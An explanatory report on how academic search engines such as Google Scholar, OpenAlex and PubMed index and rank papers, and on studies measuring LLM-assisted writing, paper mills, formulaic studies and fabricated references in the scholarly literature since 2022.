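# How academic search engines cope with large numbers of low-quality generated papers

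## How academic search works and what counts as a low-quality generated paper

An academic search engine takes a query and returns scholarly papers. Google Scholar is the best-known free one. PubMed covers biomedicine, universities pay for Scopus and Web of Science, and the newer services Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex offer their data for free. All of them were developed when writing a paper still took weeks of work. Language models, programs that learn to produce text from large amounts of it, have removed much of that work, and generated papers now appear in the same collections as everything else.

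A *generated paper* is one whose text, and sometimes analysis, came largely from a language model. A *low-quality paper* is one that is fabricated, wrong, or useless to readers, whether a person or a model wrote it. The two groups overlap only partly. Readers need protection from low-quality papers, but much of the worry about AI in publishing is about generated ones.

### From a PDF to the first page of results

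Google Scholar does most of its work before anyone enters a query. Its crawlers, programs that follow links and copy what they find, visit publishers' sites, university repositories and authors' home pages. Other engines rely more on records that publishers and repositories send them. According to OpenAlex's *How it's built*, that index takes records from PubMed, thousands of institutional repositories, and agencies such as Crossref, which register permanent identifiers for papers. It also extracts text from open-access PDFs.

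Next, indexing software turns each file into an entry with a title, authors, a date and a reference list, and stores it in the index, the collection from which the engine can return results. OpenAlex's software compares each new record with existing works and adds detail to the existing work if it finds a match, while a repository deposit that matches nothing becomes a new work, according to OpenAlex. Other programs merge duplicates, group name variants such as "J. Smith" and "John A. Smith" under one person, and label each work by topic. None of these steps requires a person to read the paper.

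Academic search engines calculate citation counts from papers' reference lists. In *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, the librarian Aaron Tay (2025) describes four steps: collect the papers, extract their references, match each reference to a paper in the index, and total the matches. Matching is the hard step because authors abbreviate journal titles, misspell names and omit details. When a reference matches nothing, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar appear to show no entry for it. Google Scholar may create a citation-only entry, which is a record built from other papers' reference lists with no document attached. Tay investigated one such entry, which had 43 citations for a paper that does not exist. Some of the citing papers are dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT, so human carelessness may well have started the error, though Tay is not sure the dates are right.

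The engine retrieves the entries that match the nurse's query, which can number many thousands for a popular topic, and then ranks them. In 2007 Google Scholar told its users that "the most relevant results will always appear on the first page". Each page holds ten results, and a busy reader may never open the second page.

Academic search engines rank papers using three kinds of signal. Text match measures how well a paper's words, or their meaning, fit the query. Citation and reputation signals rely on the behaviour of other researchers, and include how many papers cite this one, how prominent those papers are (the idea behind PageRank, Google's original method for ranking web pages), who wrote it and where it appeared. Judgements of content come from readers of the paper, such as a peer reviewer, a curator or, more recently, a language model that assesses the methods. Text match takes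 little computation but doesn't measure whether a paper's claims are true. Citations take years to build up, so last month's papers have almost none, whether they are good or bad. Reading a paper takes the most work, but it is the only one of these methods that examines the evidence directly.

Google Scholar ranks papers by their full text, venue, author, and how often and how recently other papers have cited them, according to its *About* page. Citation counts are "an important part" of the ranking, according to its *Publisher Support* page, and Google Scholar combines the counts for the preprint, conference and journal versions of a work. Google does not publish the weight of each factor. A 2009 study, *Google Scholar's Ranking Algorithm*, tried to infer the weights from search results. Citation counts had the most weight, a query word in the title helped a lot, and repeating the word in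 the full text made almost no difference. The engine therefore seemed better suited to finding standard literature than new or dissenting work. The weights may have changed a good deal since then.

### Precision and recall

Precision is the share of returned papers that are relevant. Recall is the share of relevant papers in the index that the search returned. If the index holds 20 papers on fasting and blood pressure, and the nurse's search returns ten results, eight of them relevant, precision is 8 out of 10, or 80%, and recall is 8 out of 20, or 40%.

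"Relevant" here usually means "on topic". Suppose three of those eight papers rest on invented data, as do five of the twelve that the search missed. Precision and recall measured by topic don't change. If only sound papers count, the index holds 12 on the topic and the list contains five of them, so precision is 50% and recall is about 42%. Suppose a filter then removes the three fabricated papers and, by mistake, one of the sound ones. Four of the six remaining results are sound and on topic, so precision rises to 67% and recall falls to 33%. Any filter that makes mistakes trades recall for precision in a similar way, so its false-positive rate, the share of acceptable papers that it wrongly flags, matters as much as the number of bad papers it catches.

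### What each index lets in

Journals do much of the filtering that readers rely on, before any search takes place. In peer review, an editor sends a manuscript to a few researchers in the field, who criticise it and recommend acceptance, changes or rejection. They mostly judge the manuscript as written and seldom repeat the analysis. The National Library of Medicine's *NIH Preprint Pilot* defines a preprint as a complete public draft that has not yet been certified by peer review. Many preprints later appear in journals, sometimes with different conclusions, but others never do.

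Google Scholar does not require papers to be vetted before it indexes them. Under its *Inclusion Guidelines for Webmasters*, an author can put a PDF on a personal website, and the crawlers should normally find it within several weeks if it has the title in a large font, the authors' names below the title and a bibliography at the end. The site must consist mainly of scholarly articles and must show abstracts without a login. Most of the other rules concern file sizes, links and fonts. A generated paper can meet these conditions as easily as any other paper.

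OpenAlex's *Sources Overview* has a heading that reads "No quality bar, by design" and likens the criteria for inclusion to arXiv's more than to those of Web of Science. The reasoning is that selective indexes have excluded excellent work for being in the wrong language or from the Global South, and that users can filter out a weak paper but cannot add back a missing one. OpenAlex covers about 255,000 journals and other sources, and users can limit a search to a trusted list, such as the 23,000 or so journals in the Directory of Open Access Journals. OpenAlex does exclude some material in practice. Asked about "AI slop" in December 2025, its chief executive, Jason Priem (2025), replied in *Questions/Answers* that staff remove problem journals and papers by hand when people report them, and that automated detection would have to come very soon. OpenAlex's *xpac* also describes more than 190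 million works, added in November 2025, that are left out of the programming interface's default results because the data about them is poorer, not because the science is judged to be poor.

Semantic Scholar, a service of the Allen Institute for AI, also gathers papers broadly. *About Semantic Scholar* lists the service's sources as publisher partnerships, data providers and web crawls, and *The Semantic Scholar Open Data Platform* (2023) reported more than 200 million papers with 2.4 billion citation links between them. arXiv, where physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post preprints, checks a little more. New authors generally need an endorsement, and volunteer moderators check that a submission is on topic and has the form of a scholarly paper, but they do not peer review it. arXiv has tightened these rules since 2025.

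PubMed, Scopus and Web of Science choose what to include mainly by journal. Journals cannot apply to PubMed directly. *About NLM's Literature Databases*, from the National Library of Medicine (NLM), lists three ways in: MEDLINE, which is the largest part, the full-text archive PubMed Central, and a collection of books. The NLM's *MEDLINE Application and Evaluation Process* requires a journal to have been publishing for at least 12 months and to have published at least 40 peer-reviewed articles. At least two consultants, usually a scientist and a medical librarian, then examine articles from its last two years, according to the NLM's *Journal Selection for MEDLINE*. PubMed also includes prominently labelled preprints of research funded by the US National Institutes of Health.

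A board of subject experts advises Scopus, the publisher Elsevier's database, and assesses each journal's editorial policy, content, citations and regularity. A statistical model also checks journals already in the database for odd patterns, and suspicious ones are referred back to the board. If the board drops a journal, its articles already in Scopus normally stay. For Web of Science, Clarivate's *Journal evaluation process and selection criteria* describes in-house editors who apply 24 quality criteria and four impact criteria, and who remove any journal that later fails on quality.

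Examining a journal takes far less work than examining every paper in it, but a journal that passes can still publish a bad paper the following month. *GPT-fabricated scientific papers on Google Scholar*, a 2024 study, provides some evidence of this. The researchers searched for two stock ChatGPT phrases, including "as of my last knowledge update", and judged that 139 of the papers they found contained undeclared machine-generated text. Of these, 89 were in journals outside the main selective lists, 19 were in journals on at least one such list, and the rest were student papers and working papers. The sample includes only papers whose authors left one of the phrases in, so it can't show what share of any index is machine-generated. Google Scholar showed all 139 as ordinary results, and its users can't limit a search to peer-reviewed work.

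### Authorship and quality

In 2005 three graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released SCIgen, a program that fills hand-written sentence patterns with computer-science jargon and adds matching graphs and references. A conference accepted one of its papers without review, and publishers later withdrew more than a hundred others from conference proceedings. Those papers got through because nobody competent had read them carefully. A reader in the field could see within a paragraph or two that the sentences did not connect, which showed both that the paper was generated and that it was no good.

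Language models write coherent text. In *Writing literature reviews with AI*, Lahlou, Gouttebroze and colleagues (2026) compared six versions of a review on food systems, a subject they knew well, made with different amounts of AI help. The model's text always seemed well written and well informed at first glance, but closer reading revealed gaps, biases and a lack of depth. The researchers think only someone who already knows the literature can catch these flaws. The comparison was qualitative and covered one topic, but a person skimming ten titles and abstracts is much less likely to notice such flaws than experts reading whole drafts in their own field.

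The papers that a filter now has to sort fall into five kinds:

- Sound work that a model has polished. The researchers did the study and wrote the draft, and the model corrected the language.
- Sound work that a model largely did. The model wrote the text and also the code, the analysis or the proof, and the result holds up.
- Thin or formulaic work on real data. The data exist and the arithmetic may be right, but the paper follows a template and tells its readers nothing they can use.
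- Work with invented data or references. The experiment never took place, or some of the cited works do not exist.
- Paper-mill products. A paper mill is a business that produces papers in bulk and sells places on the author list.

These kinds overlap somewhat. "Paper-mill product" describes how a paper was sold, and such a paper may also be formulaic or contain invented data. Paper mills also operated well before ChatGPT, using human writers.

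A generated paper is not necessarily a low-quality one. For example, a hospital team might run a careful trial, write it up in Portuguese and have a model translate the article into English. The article counts as generated because nearly every English word came from the model, and a program that analyzes wording could reasonably flag it. But the translation does not make the trial any worse, so removing the article would be a false positive that disadvantages people who do not write in English.

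A model might also find a new theorem and write it up with a proof in the formal language of a checker such as Lean, which verifies every step. The proof is correct, even though the machine did nearly all the work. The reader still has to judge whether the formal statement matches what the article claims in words and whether the theorem is interesting. A paper with a correct proof of a trivial statement would still be low-quality, just as it would be if a person had written it.

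Formulaic work is harder to judge. A researcher might, without any AI help, take a large public health survey, pick one habit and one disease, report a statistical link, and then repeat the process with the next pair. At the usual 5% threshold, 100 pairs with no real connection will yield about five "significant" links by chance. A paper that reports one of the five misleads its readers, although every number in it is real. OpenAlex defends the inclusion of weak studies partly because many small ones can add up to a strong meta-analysis, a pooled analysis of earlier results. That works only if the 95 null results are available too, and a researcher working this way has little reason to publish them. Telling which formulaic papers are low-quality and which are merely modest takes knowledge of the field.

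A fluent paper that reports nonexistent data is clearly low-quality, whether a model or a person invented the data, but it is very hard to spot. If the fabrication is competent, the text shows no sign of it. The evidence is outside the paper, such as a dataset that nobody can produce or an ethics committee with no record of the study. A search engine that ranks by text match has no access to this evidence.

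Authorship and quality are therefore separate properties, even if easily generated text makes some kinds of bad paper more common. Published figures do not always measure either one. *GPT-fabricated scientific papers on Google Scholar* identified 227 papers containing ChatGPT's stock phrases and excluded 88, in some cases because their authors had acknowledged using the tool, so the remaining 139 were selected mainly for lack of disclosure. That count could leave out a worthless paper that acknowledged ChatGPT and include a sound study with an undeclared, model-written introduction.

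## How many generated papers there are and which signs of quality they have weakened

No one has counted generated papers directly. The available figures are submission totals and estimates based on word choice, and neither measures the papers' quality. A few studies have looked at quality separately.

### Submissions

arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to figures that Gault (2026) reported for the news site 404 Media. The first doubling took eight years and the second took two. As a yearly rate, growth went from about 10% to about 40%.

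arXiv's public counter, *Monthly Submissions* (2026), covers new submissions received, so it measures what moderators have to sort and not what they accept. It also can't separate bad papers from good ones that took less time. Models now write code, process data and translate drafts, and some of the extra papers are presumably sound work that would have appeared a year later, or never. arXiv's staff do see the papers, and they describe more "thin papers of narrow scope" and more single studies cut up into several articles. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault that a fairly small group of authors sends in many of the low-quality papers. Neither statement came with a percentage.

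Measured growth also depends on the starting year. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) tracks paper counts by discipline and region from 2015 to 2025. Growth in computer science and physics sped up after 2022, which the researchers associate with language models. Biomedical output also jumped in 2023, especially in Asia, but they think most of that jump was a recovery from the year before, when the pandemic had probably held output down.

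### Estimating assistance from vocabulary

*Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2024) estimates how many papers were written with help from a language model. It adapts a method for measuring a pandemic's toll, which compares actual deaths with the number predicted from earlier years. For each word in 14.4 million PubMed abstracts, the researchers extended the 2021–22 trend to 2024 and compared it with the actual frequency. "Delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as expected. The share of abstracts containing "potential", a much more common word, was 4.5 percentage points higher than expected.

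World events also change the words that abstracts use. But the excess words of the pandemic years were almost all about content, such as "remdesivir", while those of 2024 were almost all about style, and no new research topic explains the sudden rise of "potential". If models caused the excess, they handled at least 4.5% of abstracts. Counting abstracts with any of 222 rarer words raised that minimum to about 11%, and the version that the team published in 2025 put it at 13.5%, according to a Chinese news report, *90%的生物医学论文有AI辅助迹象* (王, 2026). These figures are minimums because a model can edit an abstract without leaving any of the listed words in it.

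Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, found a way to get from a minimum to an estimate. Let *q* be the share of papers that contain a given marker word, *h* the share that would contain it if people had written everything unaided, and *m* the share of model-assisted papers that contain it. If *b* is the share of papers with model assistance, then

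*q* = (1 − *b*)*h* + *bm*, and so *b* = (*q* − *h*) / (*m* − *h*).

Counting gives *q*, and the trend from 2018 to 2022 gives *h*. Nobody can observe *m*, but it can't be greater than 1, and setting it to 1 gives the lowest possible *b*. In December 2025, for example, 50% of abstracts contained the word "these", compared with an expected 33%. The older method would put assistance at 17% at least, while the formula gives a minimum of 0.17/0.67, or about 25%.

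Any single word misses most assisted papers, so the team counted papers that contain at least one word from a list. As the list gets longer, nearly every assisted paper contains a listed word, so *m* approaches 1 and the minimum approaches the true share. But if the list gets too long, nearly every unaided paper contains one too, and the remaining difference is too small to measure. The team chose the list that gave the highest minimum with an acceptable error. In simulated collections, where they had set the true share, the method came within two percentage points of it.

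They then applied it to the full texts of 1.19 million open-access papers in PubMed Central and estimated the share of papers at 52% for 2024, 77% for 2025 and 89% for December 2025.

The 2024 estimates of 13.5% and 52% differ mainly because they use different formulas and different amounts of text. The new formula raises the figure for abstracts from 13.5% to 31%. Most of the remaining difference comes from using the whole paper, since one edited section is enough for a paper to count. The collections also differ somewhat, because many papers with an abstract in PubMed have no open full text. Text length has a large effect on the estimate. In December 2025, 89% of papers showed signs of assistance somewhere, but the estimate for a random 255-word passage was only 40%. For passages of that length, it was 68% in discussion sections and 32% in methods sections.

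The weak point is *h*, which depends on a trend from before ChatGPT, because people may pick up words that models use often from reading them, or start to avoid them. Bekkerman and colleagues found that "delve" peaked in 2024 and fell sharply in 2025. Holzwarth and colleagues expect such changes to be smaller and slower than the effect of direct editing with models. They cite a mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley in which over 70% of respondents used models for help with writing.

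But even a perfect estimate of *b* would measure only assistance, so a careful trial in which a model smoothed one paragraph would count the same as a fabricated paper that a model wrote entirely. Much of the use looks like help with English, since the 2025 estimate was 37% for countries where most people speak English natively and 72% for the rest. Andrew Gray of University College London told 王 that detection tools can't separate text that a model wrote from text that it only tidied up, which makes it hard for journals to use these tools to pick out poor generated work.

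*Fine-Grained Detection of AI-Generated Writing in the Biomedical Literature* looked for heavier use of AI in papers published in 2025 by 13 major biomedical journals. Pangram, a program that estimates from a text's wording whether a model wrote it, classed at least one passage as AI-written in 12.4% of these papers. The journals aren't a sample of PubMed Central, so this number doesn't conflict with the PubMed Central figure. Papers that a model largely wrote should be rarer in these journals than papers with at least one AI-written passage, unless the detector misses many of them.

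### Polished writing and publication

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, examined the number of papers and, less directly, their quality. They collected 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024 on arXiv, bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (mainly social sciences and law). To learn how LLM-assisted text differs from other text, they had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and compared the word frequencies of the two versions. They dated each author's adoption of a language model to that author's first preprint flagged as LLM-assisted.

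After adopting language models, authors posted 36% more papers on arXiv, 53% more on bioRxiv and 60% more on SSRN than similar authors who hadn't adopted them. Authors with Asian names at Asian institutions had the largest increases, between 43% and 89% depending on the repository. This doesn't prove that the models caused the increase. Someone entering a productive spell may be more inclined to try ChatGPT, and an author who posts more papers also has more chances to be flagged as an adopter.

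On quality, the researchers asked whether complex writing was still associated with success in peer review. They measured complexity by reversing the Flesch Reading Ease score, which falls as sentences and words get longer. They counted a preprint posted since 2023 as successful if it had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. In all three repositories, papers with no sign of assistance were more likely to be published if their writing was more complex. The relationship was reversed for assisted papers. The same reversal appeared when the researchers measured syllables per word or promotional language, and again in reviewers' scores for all 7,243 submissions to the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference.

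So sophisticated prose was still a good sign in papers that people had written unaided. But a reader skimming results usually can't tell which papers those are, and Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that they made up only about a tenth of biomedical papers in December 2025. If the pattern from 2024 still holds, a reader who takes sophisticated prose as a good sign will often be wrong. Mathijs de Vaan, one of the researchers, said in AIChE's *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question* (2026) that evaluators now face more articles and also weaker ones that "look really good on the outside".

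Publication by June 2024 is a rough measure of quality, because a preprint from that spring had only a few months to get through review and journals publish plenty of bad papers. A journal's records are better evidence because they also include rejected submissions. Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *More Versus Better*, analysed all 6,957 first submissions to the management journal *Organization Science* from January 2021 to February 2026. Submissions were 42% higher from January 2024 to November 2025 than from January 2022 to November 2023. The earlier period includes a year when ChatGPT was already available, so the rise since before its release may well be larger.

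The team scored each abstract with Pangram from 0 to 100% and compared the scores with editors' decisions after ChatGPT's release:

| Pangram score | Submissions | Rejected without review | Invited to revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 11.9% |
| 15–30% | 771 | 38.9% | 13.1% |
| 30–70% | 717 | 56.8% | 5.6% |
| Above 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 3.2% |

Light AI use did no visible harm (the difference in invitations between the top two rows could be chance). Heavy use went with much worse outcomes, and Gartenberg and colleagues think it unlikely that editors were rejecting papers because they recognised the style. The gap also remained after adjusting for readability. But when the team compared submissions by the same author, the AI score no longer had a significant effect on decisions. This suggests that the score partly reflects which authors rely heavily on models, and perhaps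 the pressure they are under. Heavily generated submissions grew more at business schools that had started publishing more in certain journals after a well-known ranking began counting articles in them.

Both studies used the Flesch readability score and found longer words or sentences in assisted text. Kusumegi and colleagues treat a low score as a sign of sophisticated writing, while Gartenberg and colleagues treat it as a sign of bad writing. Gartenberg and colleagues also found that average readability at the journal dropped by 1.28 standard deviations between January 2021 and January 2026.

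### Formulaic papers and paper mills

Some of the clearest evidence of worthless papers comes from one dataset, the US National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES). The survey interviews and examines around 10,000 people in each two-year cycle and publishes the data, and free software libraries can extract any of its hundreds of variables. In *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025) found 341 papers over a decade that used NHANES to link one factor to one health condition. There were an average of four a year from 2014 to 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in 2024 by 9 October.

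Depression was the most studied condition, with 28 papers, each reporting a statistically significant link to some factor, such as blood cadmium or overactive bladder. When Suchak and colleagues applied a standard correction for chance findings, treating the 28 tests as if one team had run them all, only 13 links remained significant. Counting unpublished null results, the true number of tests was probably well above 28, and a stricter correction might remove a few more links. Many papers also used only some of the available years of data without explaining why, including ten of the 14 papers on one inflammation index. This makes it possible to try different years until a result appears. In a commentary on the study, *More science friction for less science fiction*, Byrne and Stender (2025) mention reports of similar manuscripts overwhelming some journals.

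It is uncertain how much of this rise is due to language models. Suchak and colleagues didn't test whether a model had written the papers, and the rise began in 2022, while ChatGPT appeared only at the end of November that year. Cheap statistical software and pressure to publish may have started it. In *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era*, Maupin, Suchak and colleagues (2025) found a steeper rise in NHANES papers that repeat another paper's combination of factor and condition. There were 12 in 2022 and 198 in 2024, while the total number of NHANES papers doubled. Six papers in one year linked the same diet and lifestyle score to chronic kidney disease.

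Maupin and colleagues also made such papers themselves. They had language models reword published NHANES articles, change the group of people supposedly studied, and adjust the numbers to fit. Each manuscript took about two hours. iThenticate, a leading plagiarism checker, found no overlap above 5% with any single source, the level at which editors start to worry. The experiment involved only three manuscripts, but it shows that a paper with an invented analysis can pass a routine plagiarism check.

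The duplicates can also be cited more than better research. Three of the papers report that low vitamin D is associated with depression. A more careful analysis of the same survey found that the association disappears after adjusting for diet quality and access to food. On Google Scholar, the three papers had 30 citations between them and the more careful analysis had two.

Paper mills are an older and larger source. Scancar, Byrne and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research*, trained a classifier on the titles and abstracts of 2,202 retracted paper-mill articles and an equal number of presumably genuine ones. It flagged 261,245 (9.9%) of 2.65 million cancer papers published between 1999 and 2024. The share flagged each year rose from about 1% in the early 2000s to more than 15% in the early 2020s, and in 2022 it passed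 10% even in the most cited tenth of journals.

A flag means that a paper's title and abstract resemble those of known paper-mill products, but genuine papers can resemble them too. In tests, the classifier caught 87% of paper-mill articles and wrongly flagged 4% of genuine ones in one set and 1% in another. Scancar and colleagues point out that if one cancer paper in ten came from a mill, the 4% rate would make about 30% of the flags false. Correcting the flagged share of 9.9% for these errors gives a true share of roughly 7% with the higher false-positive rate and 10% with the lower one. Both estimates may be too high, because the genuine papers in the tests came mostly from elite journals and from Nordic and Taiwanese institutions, and honest but routine studies from ordinary hospitals may look more like paper-mill products than those do.

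Flagged papers peaked in 2022 and then declined slightly. Most therefore date from before ChatGPT, and the total is not a count of generated papers. The decline could mean that publishers have acted against paper mills, that PubMed hasn't yet listed all the recent papers, or that the mills have switched from templates to language models, whose output a classifier trained on older papers would probably miss.

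### Systems that write whole papers

A person still did part of the work in the two-hour experiment, but some newer systems are meant to go from an idea to a finished manuscript on their own. The AI Scientist, which the Tokyo company Sakana AI released in 2024, proposes a machine-learning experiment, writes and runs the code, plots the results, drafts the paper and has a language model review it. Sakana put the cost at about $15 a paper. At that price, it would cost about $300,000 to generate 20,000 papers, which is roughly how much arXiv's September intake grew between 2024 and 2026.

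In 2025 Sakana submitted three papers from the second version to a workshop at ICLR, with the organisers' consent. One scored high enough for acceptance, and Sakana withdrew it as planned. Workshops are much less selective than the main conference, and Sakana's own staff judged that none of the three papers met the conference's standard. FARS, a system from the company Analemma, divides the work among several agents. In a public run in February 2026 it produced 100 short papers in under ten days, at a cost of about $1,000 each. Analemma published scores from an automated reviewer, which are weak evidence that the findings are correct.

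Models have improved greatly since Sakana's test, so its results are a poor guide to the best papers such systems can produce today. The costs are a better guide to bulk production, since someone who only wants another line on a CV doesn't need the best system.

### Fluency, length and references

The main evidence that little has changed comes from Bekkerman and colleagues, who analysed 2.5 million full texts from arXiv and PubMed Central. They found that most features of scientific writing continued their pre-2023 trends. Of 14,484 common words, about 1,070 departed from their earlier trends. Variety of vocabulary showed no break in trend, and the density of technical terms kept rising. They conclude that language models have not caused a broad decline in scientific writing so far. This is a fair conclusion about the prose, but the findings are weaker evidence about the quality of the research,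 because worthless papers with normal vocabulary and plenty of technical terms would not change these averages.

Fluent prose still impresses people. In a small trial described in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, 20 experts rated passages that a model had improved as more understandable and more exciting overall. *Large language models reshape the language of science* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) may explain why readability scores at *Organization Science* have fallen nonetheless. In 21 million abstracts, it found that words became markedly more complex in 2024 while sentence structure became simpler. A reader may find such text easy to follow even though a formula that counts syllables gives it a low readability score.

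Papers were already getting longer before ChatGPT. In the data of Bekkerman and colleagues, they lengthened fastest in 2020 and 2021, during the pandemic, and computer-science papers have stayed about the same length since. These averages can't show whether long papers were ever better than short ones. But writing a long paper used to take at least some work, and a model can now turn an outline into 8,000 words in minutes.

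Reference lists have grown in all five disciplines that Bekkerman and colleagues studied. In computer science the average list grew from 682 words in 2015 to 1,261 in 2025, though growth there has levelled off. In the health and life sciences growth has sped up recently, and the team suspects that researchers there have begun using models to search the literature. Some of the change may be an improvement, since Kusumegi and colleagues found that authors who adopted models cited somewhat newer and less famous work, and more books. However, a long list no longer shows that the authors found the works themselves, let alone read them, and some lists now include works that do not exist.

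## How academic search results have changed since 2022

People who complain that AI has ruined academic search usually combine three claims: that low-quality generated papers are in the index, that they appear in ordinary searches, and that they push better papers out of the top results. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others.

Suppose an index holds 1,000 papers on fasting and blood pressure, and 100 of them are worthless generated ones. If all 100 rank below 200th, almost nobody sees them. If one ranks eighth, it appears on the first page of an ordinary search, but it makes the results worse only if it displaces a better paper. In 2019, that place might have gone to an equally useless paper written by a person.

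Most of the published research is only about what the index contains. It relies on chatbot phrases, references to nonexistent papers, and invented author names, which are all easy to search for.

### Searching for chatbot phrases

The best-known study, *GPT-fabricated scientific papers on Google Scholar* (2024), found 139 questionable papers by searching for two stock ChatGPT phrases.

The team then searched the web for the titles of the questionable papers on health and the environment. The 20 health papers appeared at 46 addresses on 20 sites, and the 27 environment papers at 56 addresses on 26 sites. ResearchGate, a network where researchers share their work, had the most copies. If a journal retracts one of these papers, the copies stay online, and Google Scholar can keep listing them without a warning.

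This proves that the papers were in the index, but it is little evidence of how prominent they were. A search for an exact phrase returns only documents that contain it, and people looking for research on fish farming don't search for "as of my last knowledge update". A search for fish farming would rank the same paper against every other paper on the subject. The team recorded positions, and found between four and nine questionable papers on each page of results for the one phrase that filled more than two pages. But those papers were ranked only against others that contained the phrase, and the team didn't consider the positions informative. Google Scholar also favours older, highly cited work, so a new paper with no citations could be on page 40 of a topic search.

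Repeating the search today would probably not measure the growth in generated papers either, because authors have had two years to learn to delete such phrases. The number of papers containing them could fall while the number of generated papers rises.

### Counting references to papers that do not exist

Fabricated references are easier to count than generated papers, because a cited work either exists or doesn't. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers dated from 2020 to 2025, taken from arXiv, bioRxiv, SSRN and a 10% sample of recent articles in PubMed Central.

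The *Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild* describes how the team matched references to known papers. The team set aside references without a title and compared the rest with a combined copy of Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. Two titles matched if they differed by at most three characters, if one was a shortened form of the other, or if the differences were small relative to their length. This step found 95.1% of the references. A language model then removed news articles, reports and other non-academic items, and corrected titles that the software had misread. The team looked up the 1.54% still unmatched on Google Scholar. A reference passed if Google Scholar had the document itself, or if at least three records cited or mentioned the title. With a lower threshold, a fabricated reference could pass just because Google Scholar had indexed the paper that contained it.

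Some real works fail all of these steps, for example because they appeared in obscure journals or because the citing author garbled the title. The share of unmatched references was fairly stable until late 2022, so Zhao and colleagues treated it as the ordinary error rate and counted only the increase since then. If *R* is the number of references in a given month and *ε* is the increase in the unmatched share since November 2022, adjusted for changes in which journals people cite, the number of fabricated references that month is

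*N* = *εR*.

In August 2025, the estimated share of references that were fabricated (*ε*) was 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% in arXiv, 0.21% in bioRxiv and 1.91% in SSRN. That is about 12,700 fabricated references in one month, nearly two-thirds of them in PubMed Central. The estimate for all of 2025 is 146,932. The data end in August, so this total uses a fitted growth curve to project the last four months.

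This method can't show which references are fabricated, and it assumes that ordinary errors did not become more common after 2022. To check the estimate, eight students searched by hand for 100 unmatched references from each collection. The share that didn't exist roughly matched the estimate.

Most affected papers have only a few bad references. On arXiv, the share of papers in which some, but no more than a tenth, of the references were unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half were unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. These counts measure how many false records enter the literature. They are a poor guide to the number of worthless papers, because a paper with one fabricated reference may otherwise be sound and a wholly invented study can have a perfect reference list.

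Screening stops only some fabricated references. Manuscripts that arXiv's moderators rejected had fabricated references at 4.5 times the rate of accepted ones, but an estimated 79% of fabricated references still got through moderation. When bioRxiv preprints later appeared in journals, 85% of their fabricated references remained. This figure excludes preprints that journals rejected, so it understates how much editors catch. The journals with the highest citation impact had clearly lower rates than the rest, but rates differed little across the broad middle range of impact.

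### Why the audits disagree

A team led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University published a much lower count of fabricated references in *The Lancet* in May 2026. The team used software to check papers added to PubMed Central between January 2023 and February 2026 and found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026). One paper in 2,828 had a fabricated reference in 2023, compared with one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in 2026 up to mid-February. Zhao and colleagues' estimate for PubMed Central in August 2025 alone is 8,140, about twice what Topaz's team found for the whole period.

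Most of the gap probably comes from which references the teams checked. Topaz's team checked only the 97.1 million of 125.6 million references that had a PubMed identifier, according to Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026). A valid identifier belongs to a real paper, so an invented reference has one only if a person or software attached it by mistake. Most invented references are presumably among the 28.5 million that the audit skipped. A reader made this point in a comment below Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*, and described a materials-science article, also outside the audit, with at least nine apparently fabricated references, one attributed to "J. Doe" and "J. Smith".

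The teams also required different kinds of proof. Topaz's team classified references one by one and used filters to remove false alarms. In a validation test, 91% of the references it flagged were in fact fabricated. The team did not measure how many fabrications its software missed, so its count is best read as a minimum. Zhao and colleagues' figure includes the effect of anything that made references harder to match after 2022, so it is best read as a rough estimate of the total.

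In both studies, the steepest rise began in mid-2024. Topaz's team points to publication delays, since papers written with the first popular chatbots would have taken months to appear. Delays can't be the whole explanation, because arXiv posts papers within days and the rise there began at about the same time. Zhao and colleagues suspect that models that search the web and assemble reference lists by themselves played a part, but didn't test this.

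In *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, written for *Nature*, Naddaf and Quill (2026) used software from Grounded AI, a company that sells reference checking, to examine about 4,000 publications from 2025 by five large publishers. *Nature*'s staff then checked the 100 most suspicious ones by hand. Of these, 65 had at least one reference that seemed to point to a nonexistent publication, 22 turned out to cite genuine publications, and 13 remained unclear. If the rate of 65 in about 4,000 held for all of the roughly 7 million scholarly publications of 2025, more than 110,000 would have an invalid reference. The true rate is probably higher, because nobody checked the other 3,900 or so by hand.

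Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GHOSTCITE*, checked 2.2 million citations in papers from eight computing conferences. Their software flagged 2,530, which 16 people spent about a month looking up. Only 739, or 29%, were invalid, and 136 of those referred to real papers but got the details badly wrong. The share of papers with an invalid citation rose from an average of 0.89% in 2020 to 2024 to 1.61% in 2025. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing-education papers, confirmed 30 of 464 candidates under deliberately strict rules. At one conference, the SIGCSE Technical Symposium, the count rose from three in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

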